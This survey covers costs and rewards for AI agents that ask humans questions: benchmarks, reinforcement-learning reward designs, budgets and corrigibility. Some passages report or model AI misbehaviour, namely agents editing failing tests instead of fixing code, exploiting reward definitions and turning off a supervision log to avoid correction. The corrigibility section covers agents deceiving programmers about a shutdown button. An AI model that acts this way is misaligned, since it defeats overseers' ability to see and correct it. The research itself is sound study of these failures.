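| Model | Database tasks, all facts given | Database tasks, must ask | Gaps found | Coding tasks, all facts given | Coding tasks, must ask | Gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
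| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

These agents could do the work and could ask for the missing facts without charge, but they still failed to get many of them. Such agents already ask too little before a designer adds any charge.

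Later models did somewhat better. GPT-5.5 passed 29% of all tasks, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4, and found 53% of the gaps, up from 25%. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 27%, up from 24% for its predecessor. Both models now have successors.

The number of questions an agent asks is a poor guide to how well it asks. On coding tasks with an average of 3.6 gaps each, Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per task but found only about a third of the gaps. GPT-5.3-Codex asked 1.5 questions per task and still found about a quarter.

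Asking everything at the start doesn't solve the problem either, because most gaps become apparent only once the work is under way. When Claude could see only the description of a database task, it found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could also explore the database.

Trinh's group sorted more than 3,600 failures by type, and each family of models had its own pattern.

- The GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs. GPT-5.4 read a note stating that a column called "economic_resilience" didn't exist in the production database, then used that column anyway to represent "stable economic conditions".
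- Claude often recognised that it was stuck and submitted its work regardless. This happened in 8 of the 20 database failures in which it had a way to ask and ended up pursuing the wrong goal or inventing facts.
- Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only 36% of its questions there were relevant. On coding tasks it asked 2.7.

A charge would probably affect these agents differently. An agent that doesn't notice a gap won't ask about it, even when asking is free. An agent that knows it is stuck might ask if asking earned a larger reward. A small charge for useless questions could make an agent like Gemini more selective, but it might also suppress some questions that find gaps.

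### Rewarding the questions that help

To find out whether training can improve these habits, Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model, by reinforcement learning. Written as a formula, the reward described earlier is

0.3 × (relevant questions) − 0.1 × (irrelevant or repeated questions) + (share of gaps found).

The last term is zero if the agent finds no gap. In a task with four gaps, an agent that finds them all with four questions earns 2.2. If it also asks eight useless questions, it earns 1.4. An agent that asks ten useless questions and finds nothing loses 1.

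This reward subtracts points only for wasted questions and adds points for good ones. With four gaps, a question that finds a new one earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, while a wasted question loses 0.1. The agent can therefore expect to gain by asking whenever it estimates more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap, so the reward strongly encourages asking.

The researchers trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, then tested both on 30 new tasks of each kind. Both versions found more of the gaps and passed more tasks, and a larger share of their questions were relevant. Each also improved on the kind of task it hadn't trained on. Training didn't reward passing a task, so the higher pass rate came from getting the missing facts.

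The method requires a list of the gaps in every training task. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) used a reward that needs only the right answer and a label saying whether the user's query is ambiguous. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* describes how they trained models to answer queries about financial tables, where a user might ask for a figure without saying which year. GPT-4o played the user and was told what the query really meant.

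Their method, CIGAsk, starts from a reward for the quality of the final answer and adds two terms. One is the counterfactual information gain of each question:

IG = log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | same conversation without the reply).

A frozen copy of the model calculates the probability of the right figure before and after the reply. If the reply "2019" raises it from 20% to 60%, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, so the reward for the question is 0.33. The reward is zero if the reply changes nothing, and a misleading reply can bring a penalty of up to 0.15.

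Like the value of information, this term rates a question by how much the answer was worth. But it is calculated after the agent receives a reply, using that reply, and it measures the change in probability instead of payoff.

The other term scores whether the model asks. The model gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous query and loses 0.3 if it answers one without asking. It also loses 0.3 if it asks about a clear query. Answering a clear query without asking adds nothing.

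Li and colleagues then removed each term in turn. Answer quality in the table is word overlap with the right answer, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Training reward for the 7-billion-parameter model | Asks about ambiguous queries | Asks about clear queries | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| Without information gain | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Without the term for deciding to ask | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
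| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |

The model in the last row received a reward for good answers and no charge for questions, yet it asked about fewer than one in eleven ambiguous queries. It had started reinforcement learning from a version that never asked. Such a model rarely produces a question, so training has little chance to reinforce asking. Rewarding information gain alone doesn't solve this, because that reward applies only to questions the model asks. The other term also penalises not asking, so it works even when the model hasn't asked.

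Without that term, the model's attempted questions failed about twice as often. In one common failure, the model wrote a question and then wrote the user's reply itself.

The full reward also produces many needless questions. About 16% of queries in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of every 100 queries, the model would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. With information gain removed from the reward, it would ask on about 12 ambiguous queries and 14 clear ones. Whether the better answers are worth the extra interruptions depends on how much each interruption burdens the human, which the study didn't measure.

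The results also depended on which model did the scoring. When the model being trained calculated its own information gain, it asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous queries, and answer quality fell to 0.607. Li and colleagues attribute this to the standard for a useful question shifting as the model changes. They ran each of these experiments once, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

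*PACT* (2026), a system for robots that help people at home, also mixes rewards and charges. The robot gets 1 point for rightly staying silent, 1 − *c* for a needed question, −*c* for a needless one and −1 for missing a question it should have asked. If the chance that a question is needed is *p*, asking earns *p* − *c* on average and silence earns 1 − 2*p*, so the robot should ask when *p* is above (1 + *c*)/3. Even at *c* = 0, it should stay silent when *p* is below one third, because the point for rightful silence acts as an additional charge on asking.

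### Training with a flat charge

None of these rewards isolates the effect of a plain charge for every question. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, came closest. Their assistant answers questions such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could mean the men's or the women's team. It can guess, list an answer for each meaning, or ask one question first. Its reward is

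accuracy − α × (questions asked) − β × (words in the answer),

with accuracy measured from 0 to 100. The charge α was 0, 2 or 20, and the prompt stated it. If asking is expected to raise accuracy by 10 points, the assistant should ask when α is 2 and not when it is 20.

The researchers ran many conversations between Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, and a simulated user. For each query and each pair of charges, they found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward and trained the model on good examples of it. Averaging keeps the model from learning to guess just because one guess was lucky. They repeated this three times and compared the trained model with two Gemini models that were only prompted.

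| Share of conversations with a question | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompt only | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompt only | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

The trained model asked a third as often at the highest charge as it did when questions were free. Two other small models showed the same trend on questions about financial tables, and the 9B model also adjusted sensibly to charges that weren't used in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash, contrary to its prompt, asked twice as often at the highest charge. Stating a charge in a prompt may therefore have no effect or the wrong one, while a charge in training reliably reduced asking.

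On average, the trained model asked about as often as it should have to maximize its reward. Berant and colleagues worked out in hindsight which actions would have earned the most reward for each query. Averaged over all the charges, this best policy asked on 35.8% of the ambiguous general-knowledge queries, and the model asked on 40.3%. On ambiguous queries about financial tables, the best policy asked on 43.5% and the model on 42.9%.

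The model was much worse at choosing which questions to drop. When the charge rises from 0 to 20, the best policy changes whether it asks on some general-knowledge queries but not others. The model made 45% of these changes, and only 49% of the changes it made were correct. It must have dropped some questions that were still worth asking and kept others that weren't, and the overall rate of asking doesn't show either mistake.

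The comparison also takes the charge as given. If a question costs the user 2 points but the designer sets the charge at 20, the model asks in 18% of conversations instead of 43%. It is then roughly following its reward but asking too little for the user's good, as the table for a single decision predicts. Skipping some of these questions may do no harm, because the model can list several answers instead of guessing. Berant's group didn't measure how much users would lose if the charge were set too high.

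### Charges for searches, tests and planning

Experiments that charge agents for other kinds of help show more ways a charge can go wrong. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave a coding agent a data file whose format it couldn't see. The agent could test one feature of the format or run its code straight away, and each test or run reduced its final reward. After training on that reward, Qwen3-8B made 2.13 tests per task instead of 2.67. But it didn't learn when a test was worth making, since it always made at least one before running any code, even when a test reduced the reward more than a run did.

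The agent adapted to the costs once Ding and colleagues gave it an estimate of how likely each format was. In a simpler puzzle, where a prize lies in one of three boxes and checking a box shrinks the prize, giving the model the probabilities raised how often it played optimally from 23% to 94%. This agrees with the results on miscalibration, since the model could weigh costs when it had good probabilities.

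The clearest sign of harm comes from an agent that answers questions about images and can search for information. In one version of its training, a correct answer earned a tenth less if the agent had used any tool. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) reports that this penalty discouraged searching on difficult questions and calls the result a "tool-shy" policy.

If searching raises the chance of a right answer from 10% to 60%, it raises the expected reward from 0.10 to 0.54, even after the penalty. The reward still favours searching here, so an agent that doesn't search has learned to avoid searching in general. When another version rewarded the agent for each search step, it searched nearly every time, whether or not searching helped.

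A penalty can also reduce an agent's use of help without harming its performance. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) penalised agents for every token in their written plans. The agents planned less often and more briefly, and their scores hardly changed. The paper suggests that with enough training, they no longer needed to write their plans down. An agent may likewise learn to do a job without asking how, but it will still need facts that only the user knows, such as which of two contradictory instructions to follow.

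### Has a charge caused under-asking or evasion?

These experiments show that a charge in training makes language models ask less. None shows that charging a model for asking people questions made it ask less than was best for those people. Berant's model asked about as often as it should have to maximize its reward. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the penalties reduced the effort required of simulated users and barely changed the task score. The agent that avoided its search tool comes closest to showing that a charge can make a model ask too little, but an agent might treat a person differently from a tool.

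By contrast, it is easy to find agents that ask too little without any charge. The agents in HiL-Bench left gaps open although questions were free, and so did the CIGAsk model trained only on answer quality. So a low rate of asking doesn't prove that a charge caused it. To prove that, researchers would have to train copies of one model with different flat charges, give them tasks with known gaps, and compare what each copy failed to ask with what a question actually costs the person answering.

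No experiment here shows a charge leading an agent to evade oversight either, but none was designed to detect evasion. The agents could answer, ask or use a tool, but they had no monitor to switch off, no approval limit to stay below and no supervisor who might step in unasked. HiL-Bench's list of failure types includes an agent that edits failing tests instead of fixing its code, which hides a fault from anyone who relies on those tests. But that agent wasn't charged for asking, so a charge can't explain its behavior.

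## How should the cost of asking be set and charged?

A flat charge per question during training makes language models ask less. Designers could instead charge only for useless questions, give the agent a fixed budget for asking, charge separately for the interruption, the answer and the delay, or require it to ask before certain actions. Each design rewards different behavior, and an agent can exploit each one differently.

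Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions. Its best guess has a 1% chance of being wrong in each of 90 safe decisions and a 30% chance in each of 10 risky ones. Each error causes a loss of 50, each question causes the human a loss of 5, and the answers are always correct. The agent knows these odds, and its reward counts the full loss from every error. An answer prevents an expected loss of 0.5 in a safe decision and 15 in a risky one. The totals below exclude the charges for asking, which affect only the agent's reward.

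| Design | Questions | Human's cost | Expected error losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 100 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Flat charge of 5 | 10 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Flat charge of 20 | 0 | 0 | 195 | 195 |
| Budget of 5 questions | 5 | 25 | 120 | 145 |
| Budget of 20 questions | 20 | 100 | 40 | 140 |

### A flat charge for every question

Under a flat charge, the agent gains from asking only when it expects the answer to prevent a loss larger than the charge. In this example, any charge between 0.5 and 15 leads to the same ten questions, so the designer doesn't need to know the human's cost exactly. But at 0.4 the agent asks about everything, and at 16 it asks about nothing.

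Bingham (2026), in *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition*, studied a method for choosing medical tests. It scores each test by the information it should provide minus a penalty for its price, and stops when no test scores above zero. Bingham notes that many methods of this general kind order no tests once they include a penalty. The paper also proves that two pieces of information can be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose an agent needs both a date and a city to book the right hotel, and either one alone is useless. If the two answers together are worth 8 and each question carries a penalty of 3, asking both gains 2. An agent that values one question at a time expects to gain nothing from either, so it asks neither.

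The agent could put both questions in one message and value them together. But if the agent is charged per message, bundling also lets it avoid most of the charge. Suppose the human's cost of 5 is 2 for the interruption and 3 for working out the answer, and all 100 decisions are open at once. The agent can send all 100 questions in one message for a single charge of 5 and avoid all its expected losses of 195. This costs the human 2 + 300 = 302, over three times the total for ten separate questions.

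Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, found a flat charge for asking hard to tune. Their agents could gather information themselves or submit an answer for the user to check. Penalizing each submission reduced the demands on the user but could also harm performance. Yao and colleagues instead penalized turning to the user twice in a row without gathering information in between. With this penalty and a second one for excessive reasoning, a small model involved the user in 19% to 29% of its actions on three tasks, compared with 38% to 87% without them. Its final score was slightly lower on one task and higher on the other two. An agent could avoid the first penalty by making a pointless search between two submissions.

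### Charging only for useless questions

This design rewards the agent for asking about things that turn out to matter, as did the reward for relevant questions that Trinh and colleagues used. Suppose a question counts as useless if the answer only confirms the agent's guess, which happens in 70% of the risky decisions and 99% of the safe ones. With a charge of 20 for each useless question, asking about a risky decision lowers the agent's reward by 14 on average and prevents an expected loss of 15. The agent therefore still asks its ten questions, whereas a flat charge of 20 stops them all, so setting the charge too high does less harm under this design.

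If the agent has to state its guess before asking, it can exploit the definition of "useless" by stating a guess it knows is wrong. Every answer then changes the stated guess, so the agent isn't charged for any of the 100 questions, and the human's cost is 500 again.

An agent may also ask something so general that a helpful person tells it everything. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model according to how much each answer raised the probability it gave to the user's true goal. When the simulated user revealed the goal even in reply to generic questions, the model tended to collect the reward without learning to ask good ones. They switched to a simulated user that gave information only in reply to specific, relevant questions. They did not charge the model for asking, but in customer-service tests the trained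 model asked for clarification 1.3 times per task, down from 4.2 before training, and the agent it assisted completed 17.8% of tasks instead of 14.9%.

Judging a question by its answer can also penalize the agent for asking a good question that gets a bad answer. Li and colleagues checked eight ambiguous cases and found that a very small model playing the user gave an answer consistent with the user's real intention in only one of them, while a larger model did so in all eight.

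Sun and colleagues based the charge for each question on how hard it was to answer. The agent could ask any number of easy questions for free, and it got a small bonus if all its questions were easy. When 33 programmers tried the agent and two other models, it asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the others. The programmers considered the number of questions about right in 79% of cases, though some complained of excessive or generic questions. The agent also asked more hard questions than the other models. Sun's group attributes this partly to simulated and real users differing in what takes them effort to answer.

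### A budget and the price it implies

A budget limits the number of questions and lets the agent choose which ones to ask. With a budget of five, the agent asks about five of the ten risky decisions. With a budget of 20, it asks about all ten and uses the remaining ten questions on safe decisions, because it gains nothing by saving them. Those ten extra questions cost the human 50 and prevent expected losses of only 5.

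A fixed budget also doesn't adjust to the number of risky decisions. If 20 of the 100 decisions are risky, an agent with a budget of ten leaves half of them unchecked, for a total of 240. Under a charge of 5, it asks about all 20, for a total of 140. If no decision is risky, the agent with the budget asks ten needless questions, for a total of 95, compared with 50 under the charge, where it asks none. But the budget ensures that the person never receives more than ten questions, whereas under the charge an agent with 100 risky decisions asks 100.

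Despite these differences, a budget for the average number of questions corresponds to a price. Let *V* be the agent's expected performance, *N* its expected number of questions and *B* the budget. The designer wants the highest *V* with *N* no greater than *B*. The method of Lagrange multipliers replaces this limit with a penalty:

*V* − λ(*N* − *B*).

The agent can't change λ*B*, so it maximises *V* − λ*N*, just as it would under a flat charge of λ. The designer sets λ to the Lagrange multiplier, the value at which the agent's best plan uses exactly the budget.

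In the example, a budget of five questions corresponds to λ = 15, and a budget of 20 to λ = 0.5. At a charge of 15, the agent neither gains nor loses by asking about a risky decision, so asking about five of them is one of its best plans. The multiplier λ is also the benefit of raising the budget by one unit, as *CLAUSE* (2025) explains for agents that search a network of facts within limits on time and text. One more question would prevent a loss of 15 under the budget of five, but only 0.5 under the budget of 20. Since a question costs the human 5, the budget of five is too small and that of 20 is too large.

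Some training methods adjust λ automatically, raising it when the agent exceeds its budget and lowering it when the agent stays below. If the work becomes riskier and the budget stays the same, these methods raise λ just as answers become more valuable. An agent that has to work under several budgets also needs several values of λ, and *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) gives each budget its own.

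A price enforces a budget only on average. If a medical test costs $60 and the budget is $30 per patient, a strict budget rules out the test for everyone, while an average budget allows it for half the patients. Bingham proved that the advantage of the average budget over the strict one is at most λ times the gap between the nearest achievable spending levels above and below the budget. A designer who needs a strict limit must impose it separately, in addition to the charge.

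### Paying to consult a stronger model

*Ask Your Advisor* combines a charge with a strict limit. Its system, ARIA (October 2026), decides when a cheap language model should get advice from a more expensive one. Both models stay fixed during training, while a separate controller learns whether to consult the advisor before a step, when progress stalls, or just before the cheap model submits its work. The controller bases its decisions on how far the work has progressed, whether the latest output contained an error, and whether the cheap model has already received advice, but not on that model's confidence. It can consult the advisor at most four times per task.

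The controller learns to maximise the return

*G* = *Y* − λ(*c̄*/Δ)*N*,

where *Y* is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and *N* is the number of consultations. The average cost of a consultation is *c̄*, and Δ is the average amount spent per task when the system consults at every opportunity. Dividing by Δ expresses the price in solved tasks. At λ = 0.1, consulting at every opportunity reduces the return by about a tenth of a solved task.

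On SWE-bench Verified coding tasks, *c̄* was $0.049 and Δ was $0.166, so each consultation reduced the return by 0.029. A consultation was therefore worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by more than about three percentage points. The paper describes this return as a Lagrangian version of a consultation budget with λ fixed in advance.

The next table compares ARIA with simpler rules. Each entry gives the success rate and the total cost of the test run.

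| | Coding | Terminal tasks | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 18.0%, $11.48 | 21.3%, $9.76 | 72.5%, $5.07 |
| Consults at random moments | 28.0%, $17.33 | 30.7%, $22.25 | 85.8%, $8.24 |
| Consults at every opportunity, up to four | 34.0%, $21.39 | 35.3%, $27.94 | 87.5%, $9.01 |
| ARIA | 48.0%, $22.09 | 34.7%, $24.93 | 93.3%, $7.77 |
| Expensive model alone | 62.0%, $45.90 | 51.3%, $60.99 | 98.3%, $22.50 |

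An agent can waste its consultation budget by using it too early. On the coding tasks, ARIA solved far more tasks than the rule that consulted at every opportunity, for about the same money. More than half of ARIA's consultations there came just before the model submitted its work, and by then a model that consults at every opportunity has probably used up its four. With a limit of ten, that rule solved about 55% of the tasks but cost more than ARIA.

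Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.35 and then to 0.5 reduced ARIA's consultations on the coding tasks from 2.78 per task to 2.03 and 1.55. Success fell from 48% to 34% and 29%. At λ = 0.35, each consultation reduces the return by 0.103, so the controller's average return was 0.34 − 2.03 × 0.103 = 0.13. With the same reduction per consultation, the controller trained at λ = 0.1 would have averaged 0.48 − 2.78 × 0.103 = 0.19. The λ = 0.35 controller therefore consulted too little to maximize its own return. This could be due to chance, or to the researchers having recalculated the policies for the higher values of λ from training runs at λ = 0.1.

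An agent may also pay for advice and then not use it. In 58% of ARIA's remaining failures on the coding tasks, the main problem was that the cheap model ignored advice it had received.

### Separate charges for interrupting, answering and delay

A flat charge works well when the advisor is a model, because interruptions don't disrupt it. For a person, the designer can charge separately for the interruption and the answer. If the charge is 2 per message and 3 per answer, the agent in the running example puts its ten risky questions in one message. It leaves out the safe ones, because each answer would add a charge of 3 to prevent a loss of only 0.5. The human's cost is 2 + 30 = 32, and the total falls from 95 to 77.

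These charges reward the agent for grouping its questions without rewarding it for adding useless ones. But the agent may hold back an urgent question until it has nine others to send with it. To prevent this, the designer also has to charge for delay.

Wang and colleagues include all these costs in their model of several agents that share one person. Each agent lacks one piece of information that it needs to finish its task. In each period it can search its records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing information, or wait. It can also submit a question and carry on searching or working until the person replies. The person is available in each period with probability *a* and answers at most one question at a time. The model adds up four costs:

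- *w* for each period in which a task is unfinished
- *c* for each search
- κ for each question submitted, which represents the interruption
- η for each answer, which represents the person's time

An agent with no other work follows two thresholds. One is the number of failed searches after which it submits its question, and the other is the number after which it stops searching while the question is pending. Each failure makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. While the person is unavailable, another search is worthwhile if

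*q*(η + *w*/*a*) > *c*,

where *q* is the chance that the search succeeds. Success saves the answer fee and an average wait of 1/*a* periods.

Suppose *w* = η = 1, *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1. There is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and if they do, each search finds it half the time. The chance of success is 30% for the first search, 4.3% for the fifth and 2.2% for the sixth. The condition requires a chance above 3.3%, so the agent stops after five failures. The submission fee doesn't affect this threshold, because the agent has already incurred it. It does affect the decision to ask, which is why a fee of 60 made the agent in the earlier example search six times before asking, once more than it would with a question pending.

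The timing of the fees therefore matters. If the designer charged both fees on submission, finding the answer would save the agent only the wait, so the agent would stop searching after four failures. If the designer charged only for answers, the agent could submit every question immediately and withdraw many of them later, after the notifications had interrupted the person.

Letting agents withdraw questions can lower the total cost even though the person answers more of them. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that can't withdraw its question searches first and asks only if the search fails, so the person answers half the time. An agent that can withdraw its question asks immediately. If the person is available, it works while they answer; otherwise, it searches. The person answers 75% of the time. This adds 0.50 in submission fees and 0.25 in answer fees, but it saves 0.75 in delay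 and 0.05 in searches, so the total falls from 3.60 to 3.55. A designer who judged agents by how rarely they ask would reject this improvement.

### When agents compete for the same person

With several agents, which question should be answered first depends on all the questions waiting. Wang and colleagues show this with three tasks that have no other work left. Task A costs 4 per period of delay, and there is a 75% chance that its agent can find the answer in the records. Task B costs 1 per period, and the chance is 10%. Task C costs 0.5, and only the person can resolve it. The person is always available.

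| Tasks waiting | Total cost if the person answers A first | Total cost if the person answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

When only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first because it is more urgent. When C is also waiting, answering A first would probably leave both B and C in the queue. The person should instead answer B while A's agent searches, since that search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C. A score calculated for each task separately would rank A and B the same way in both cases, so no such score can always be right.

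The paper's solution is to calculate how much each pair of tasks delays the other. The pairwise price of shared attention is

Δ = *V*(A and B sharing one person) − *V*(A alone) − *V*(B alone),

where *V* is the lowest possible expected cost. If neither agent can find its answer or do other work, Δ is the smaller of the two delay costs divided by *a*. With delay costs of 4 and 1 and a person who is available half the time, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so Δ = 2.

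A central program estimates the future cost of each plan by adding the costs of the separate tasks and the prices of all the pairs, then picks the plan with the lowest total. Wang and colleagues tested this on 864 sets of three or four tasks, small enough that they could calculate the best possible result.

| Method | Average cost above the minimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| With pairwise prices | 0.07% | 1.87% |
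| Treats each agent as having its own person | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always asks and never searches | 30.9% | 236% |
| Searches once, then asks | 43.1% | 138% |

The pairwise prices matter more when more agents share the person. They saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48, compared with treating each agent as having its own person. But they require a good estimate of how often the person is available. When the estimate was 0.2 too low, the method without the prices did slightly better on average.

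In another test, language model agents chose suppliers for four purchases, and a scripted human supplied the missing delivery deadlines. The agents made no errors, so only the timing of searches and questions affected the cost. When the human was available a quarter of the time and a search cost 1.5, the average cost was 40.3 with pairwise prices and 46.6 without them. The saving averaged 11% but varied widely between the ten sets of purchases. When the human was always available and searches cost the same, the prices made no difference.

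An agent acting for itself ignores the other agents' delays. A search in this test succeeded 24% of the time. For a waiting agent, success saves an answer fee of 0.5 and an average wait of four periods, each costing 1. The search is therefore worth 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08, less than its cost of 1.5. But if another agent also needs the human, and neither has other work left, a successful search can save that agent four periods of waiting too. This raises the search's value to 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.04, above the cost of 1.5. A charge that covers only the human's time is therefore too low when other agents are waiting.

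Wang and colleagues recommend charging the agent for the attention each question uses. Under such a system, an agent that reports its own deadlines could exaggerate its urgency to get answers sooner.

### Questions the agent has to ask

A designer can also require the agent to ask before certain actions, such as payments or deletions. The rule adds no reward, but it guarantees that the agent asks before those actions even when it is wrongly sure of itself. For example, if the rule covers eight of the ten risky decisions and twelve of the safe ones, the agent asks those 20 questions without charge. It then chooses whether to ask about the remaining decisions, including two risky ones, at a charge of 5 per question.

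| | Agent knows the risks | Agent thinks every decision is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Charge of 5 only | 95 | 195 |
| Charge of 5 and mandatory questions | 149 | 169 |

The rule raises the total cost by 54 if the agent judges its risks correctly and lowers it by 26 if the agent is overconfident. The rule becomes more valuable as errors become more costly. If an error in any of the eight risky decisions costs 500 instead of 50, leaving all eight unchecked has an expected cost of 1,200, while the 20 mandatory questions still cost the human 100.

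*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives interruptions, questions, errors and privacy separate weights, but argues that a penalty can't protect permission because a large enough benefit would outweigh it. For example, an agent that loses 100 points for acting without permission will still act if it expects to gain 150. The paper therefore removes external actions that lack verified permission from the agent's options, while still letting it ask. A record lists what the agent may do, for what purpose and until when, and only verified consent can extend it. This helps prevent the agent from getting one vague approval and applying it to everything.

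The agent may still look for an unlisted action that achieves the same result, and charging for mandatory questions encourages this. Suppose a listed action is worth 10 to the agent and an unlisted substitute is worth 8. The agent prefers the listed action when the mandatory question is free, but a charge of 5 reduces that action's value to 5, and the agent switches to the substitute. The designer should therefore make mandatory questions free.

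### Matching the charge to the situation

A flat charge is suitable when each question takes about the same effort and the agent judges its own errors well. Separate charges are better when the agent can group its questions or when several agents share one person. If the person has a fixed amount of time, the agent's questions need a strict budget, and the multiplier shows whether that budget is too small. Charging only for useless questions works best in training, where the designer knows what information each task is missing. Mandatory questions are worth the extra interruptions when a single error could do severe damage.

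The right cost of asking can also change during the day. Berant and colleagues trained an assistant that takes this cost from its prompt, so a designer could adjust it without retraining, for example by lowering it while the user is driving and can't take in a long answer, then raising it afterwards.

As with a single decision, matching the charge to the human's cost works in these designs only if the agent's reward also includes the losses from its errors. The model of Wang and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that agents never act on a guess, so an agent must find the answer or ask for it, however high the fee. Real agents can guess, so a charge can stop them from asking when they should. In the running example, if only 30% of errors affect the reward, a question about a risky decision is worth 4.5 to the agent. A charge of 5 therefore stops it from asking, and the total rises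 from 95 to 195.

If the reward misses the same share of every kind of error, the designer can reduce the charge by that share. Here that means a charge of 1.5, and the agent asks its ten questions again. This doesn't work if errors in risky decisions are the hardest to notice. Suppose the reward includes every error in the safe decisions but only 2% of those in the risky ones. A question then spares the agent an expected loss of 0.5 in a safe decision and 0.3 in a risky one. At a charge of 0.4, the agent asks about all 90 safe decisions and none of the risky ones, for a total of 600, which is worse than asking about everything. No flat charge can make this agent ask about only the risky decisions. The designer has to detect more of the errors in risky decisions or make questions about those decisions mandatory.

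## Can an agent pay for its questions and still accept correction?

Interventions also take people's time, because someone has to notice the problem, stop the agent and usually explain what went wrong. A designer who charges an agent for questions might therefore want to charge it for interventions as well. An agent that keeps quiet to avoid the charge for questions still leaves people free to step in. But it can avoid a charge for interventions either by working more carefully or by making sure that nobody can step in.

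### A charge for being corrected

Suppose a question takes 1 unit of a person's time, and the designer correctly charges the agent 1 for asking. A supervisor reads the agent's log and steps in on 20% of tasks. Each intervention takes 5 units of the supervisor's time and prevents an average loss of 8. The agent overrates its own work, so it expects an intervention to prevent a loss of only 2. It can turn off the log with 0.2 units of effort.

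| Charge per intervention | Agent's expected gain per task with the log on | With the log off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 0.2 × (2 − 5) = −0.6 | −0.2 |

If interventions are free, the agent leaves the log on. If each one is charged at 5, the agent turns the log off, and people lose 0.2 × (8 − 5) = 0.6 per task, even though the charge equals the supervisor's cost of intervening. The charge for questions doesn't affect this choice, so the agent may keep asking every question it should while nobody can see what else it does. It could instead ask a question just to avoid an intervention, but that costs 1, while turning off the log costs 0.2.

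An agent that knew the true value of interventions would leave the log on at either charge. The charge causes harm when the agent underestimates its errors or when its reward leaves them out, which is when people most need to step in. The designer can still track the supervisor's time but should leave it out of the agent's reward.

Leaving out a penalty for being stopped solves only part of the problem. If an agent expects to earn 10 more points from a task and someone stops it, it loses those points, which works like a 10-point penalty even though no designer chose it.

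Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, argue against penalizing an agent for turning off logs or switches. A penalty for deception, for example, gives the agent a reason to look for ways of misleading people that don't meet the designer's definition of deception. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They would rather build an agent that has no reason to resist correction.

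### Paying the agent for being stopped

An early proposal was to cancel the loss an AI would suffer from being corrected. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person ready to use a detonator to destroy an AI if it turns against people. An AI planning to do so would first try to get control of the detonator. If it valued its own destruction as highly as success, it would have no reason to. It might still turn against people, but probably by a simpler plan that left the detonator alone.

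To get this indifference, Armstrong changes the AI's utility in every outcome where somebody stops it:

new utility = old utility − *U*(stopped) + *U*(not stopped),

where each *U* is an average over outcomes with the same history up to that moment. An agent that expects 10 from carrying on and 0 from being stopped therefore receives 10 when somebody stops it. It gains nothing by making that more or less likely.

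Soares and colleagues show how precisely the agent's reward for being shut down must be set. In their model, the agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. Suppose its work is worth 10 units of utility if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will. By deceiving the programmers, the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but it loses 1 unit of utility by doing so. Under the formula in their proof, the agent deceives them to keep running if shutdown is worth less than 7.75, and deceives them to get itself shut down if shutdown is worth more than 10.25. In the second case, it might even do harm on purpose so that somebody presses the button. As the loss from deceiving shrinks, both thresholds approach 10.

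Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated the same problem in a car factory. The agent earns a reward of 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 for each one after that. An electric car earns 1. People press the button after six steps unless the agent gives up a tenth of its output to lobby them. With these rewards, the agent lobbies for a later press. If an electric car earns 2 after the press, the agent doesn't lobby at all, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier press. People have to set this reward before they press the button, because the agent would lobby them about it if they left the choice until then.

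Indifference has other weaknesses. Armstrong warns that the formula breaks down if the AI becomes certain that it will be stopped, since it then has no outcomes to compare with. A self-improving AI might also undermine the arrangement when it rewrites its own goals. The paper by Soares and colleagues sets five requirements for a shutdown button:

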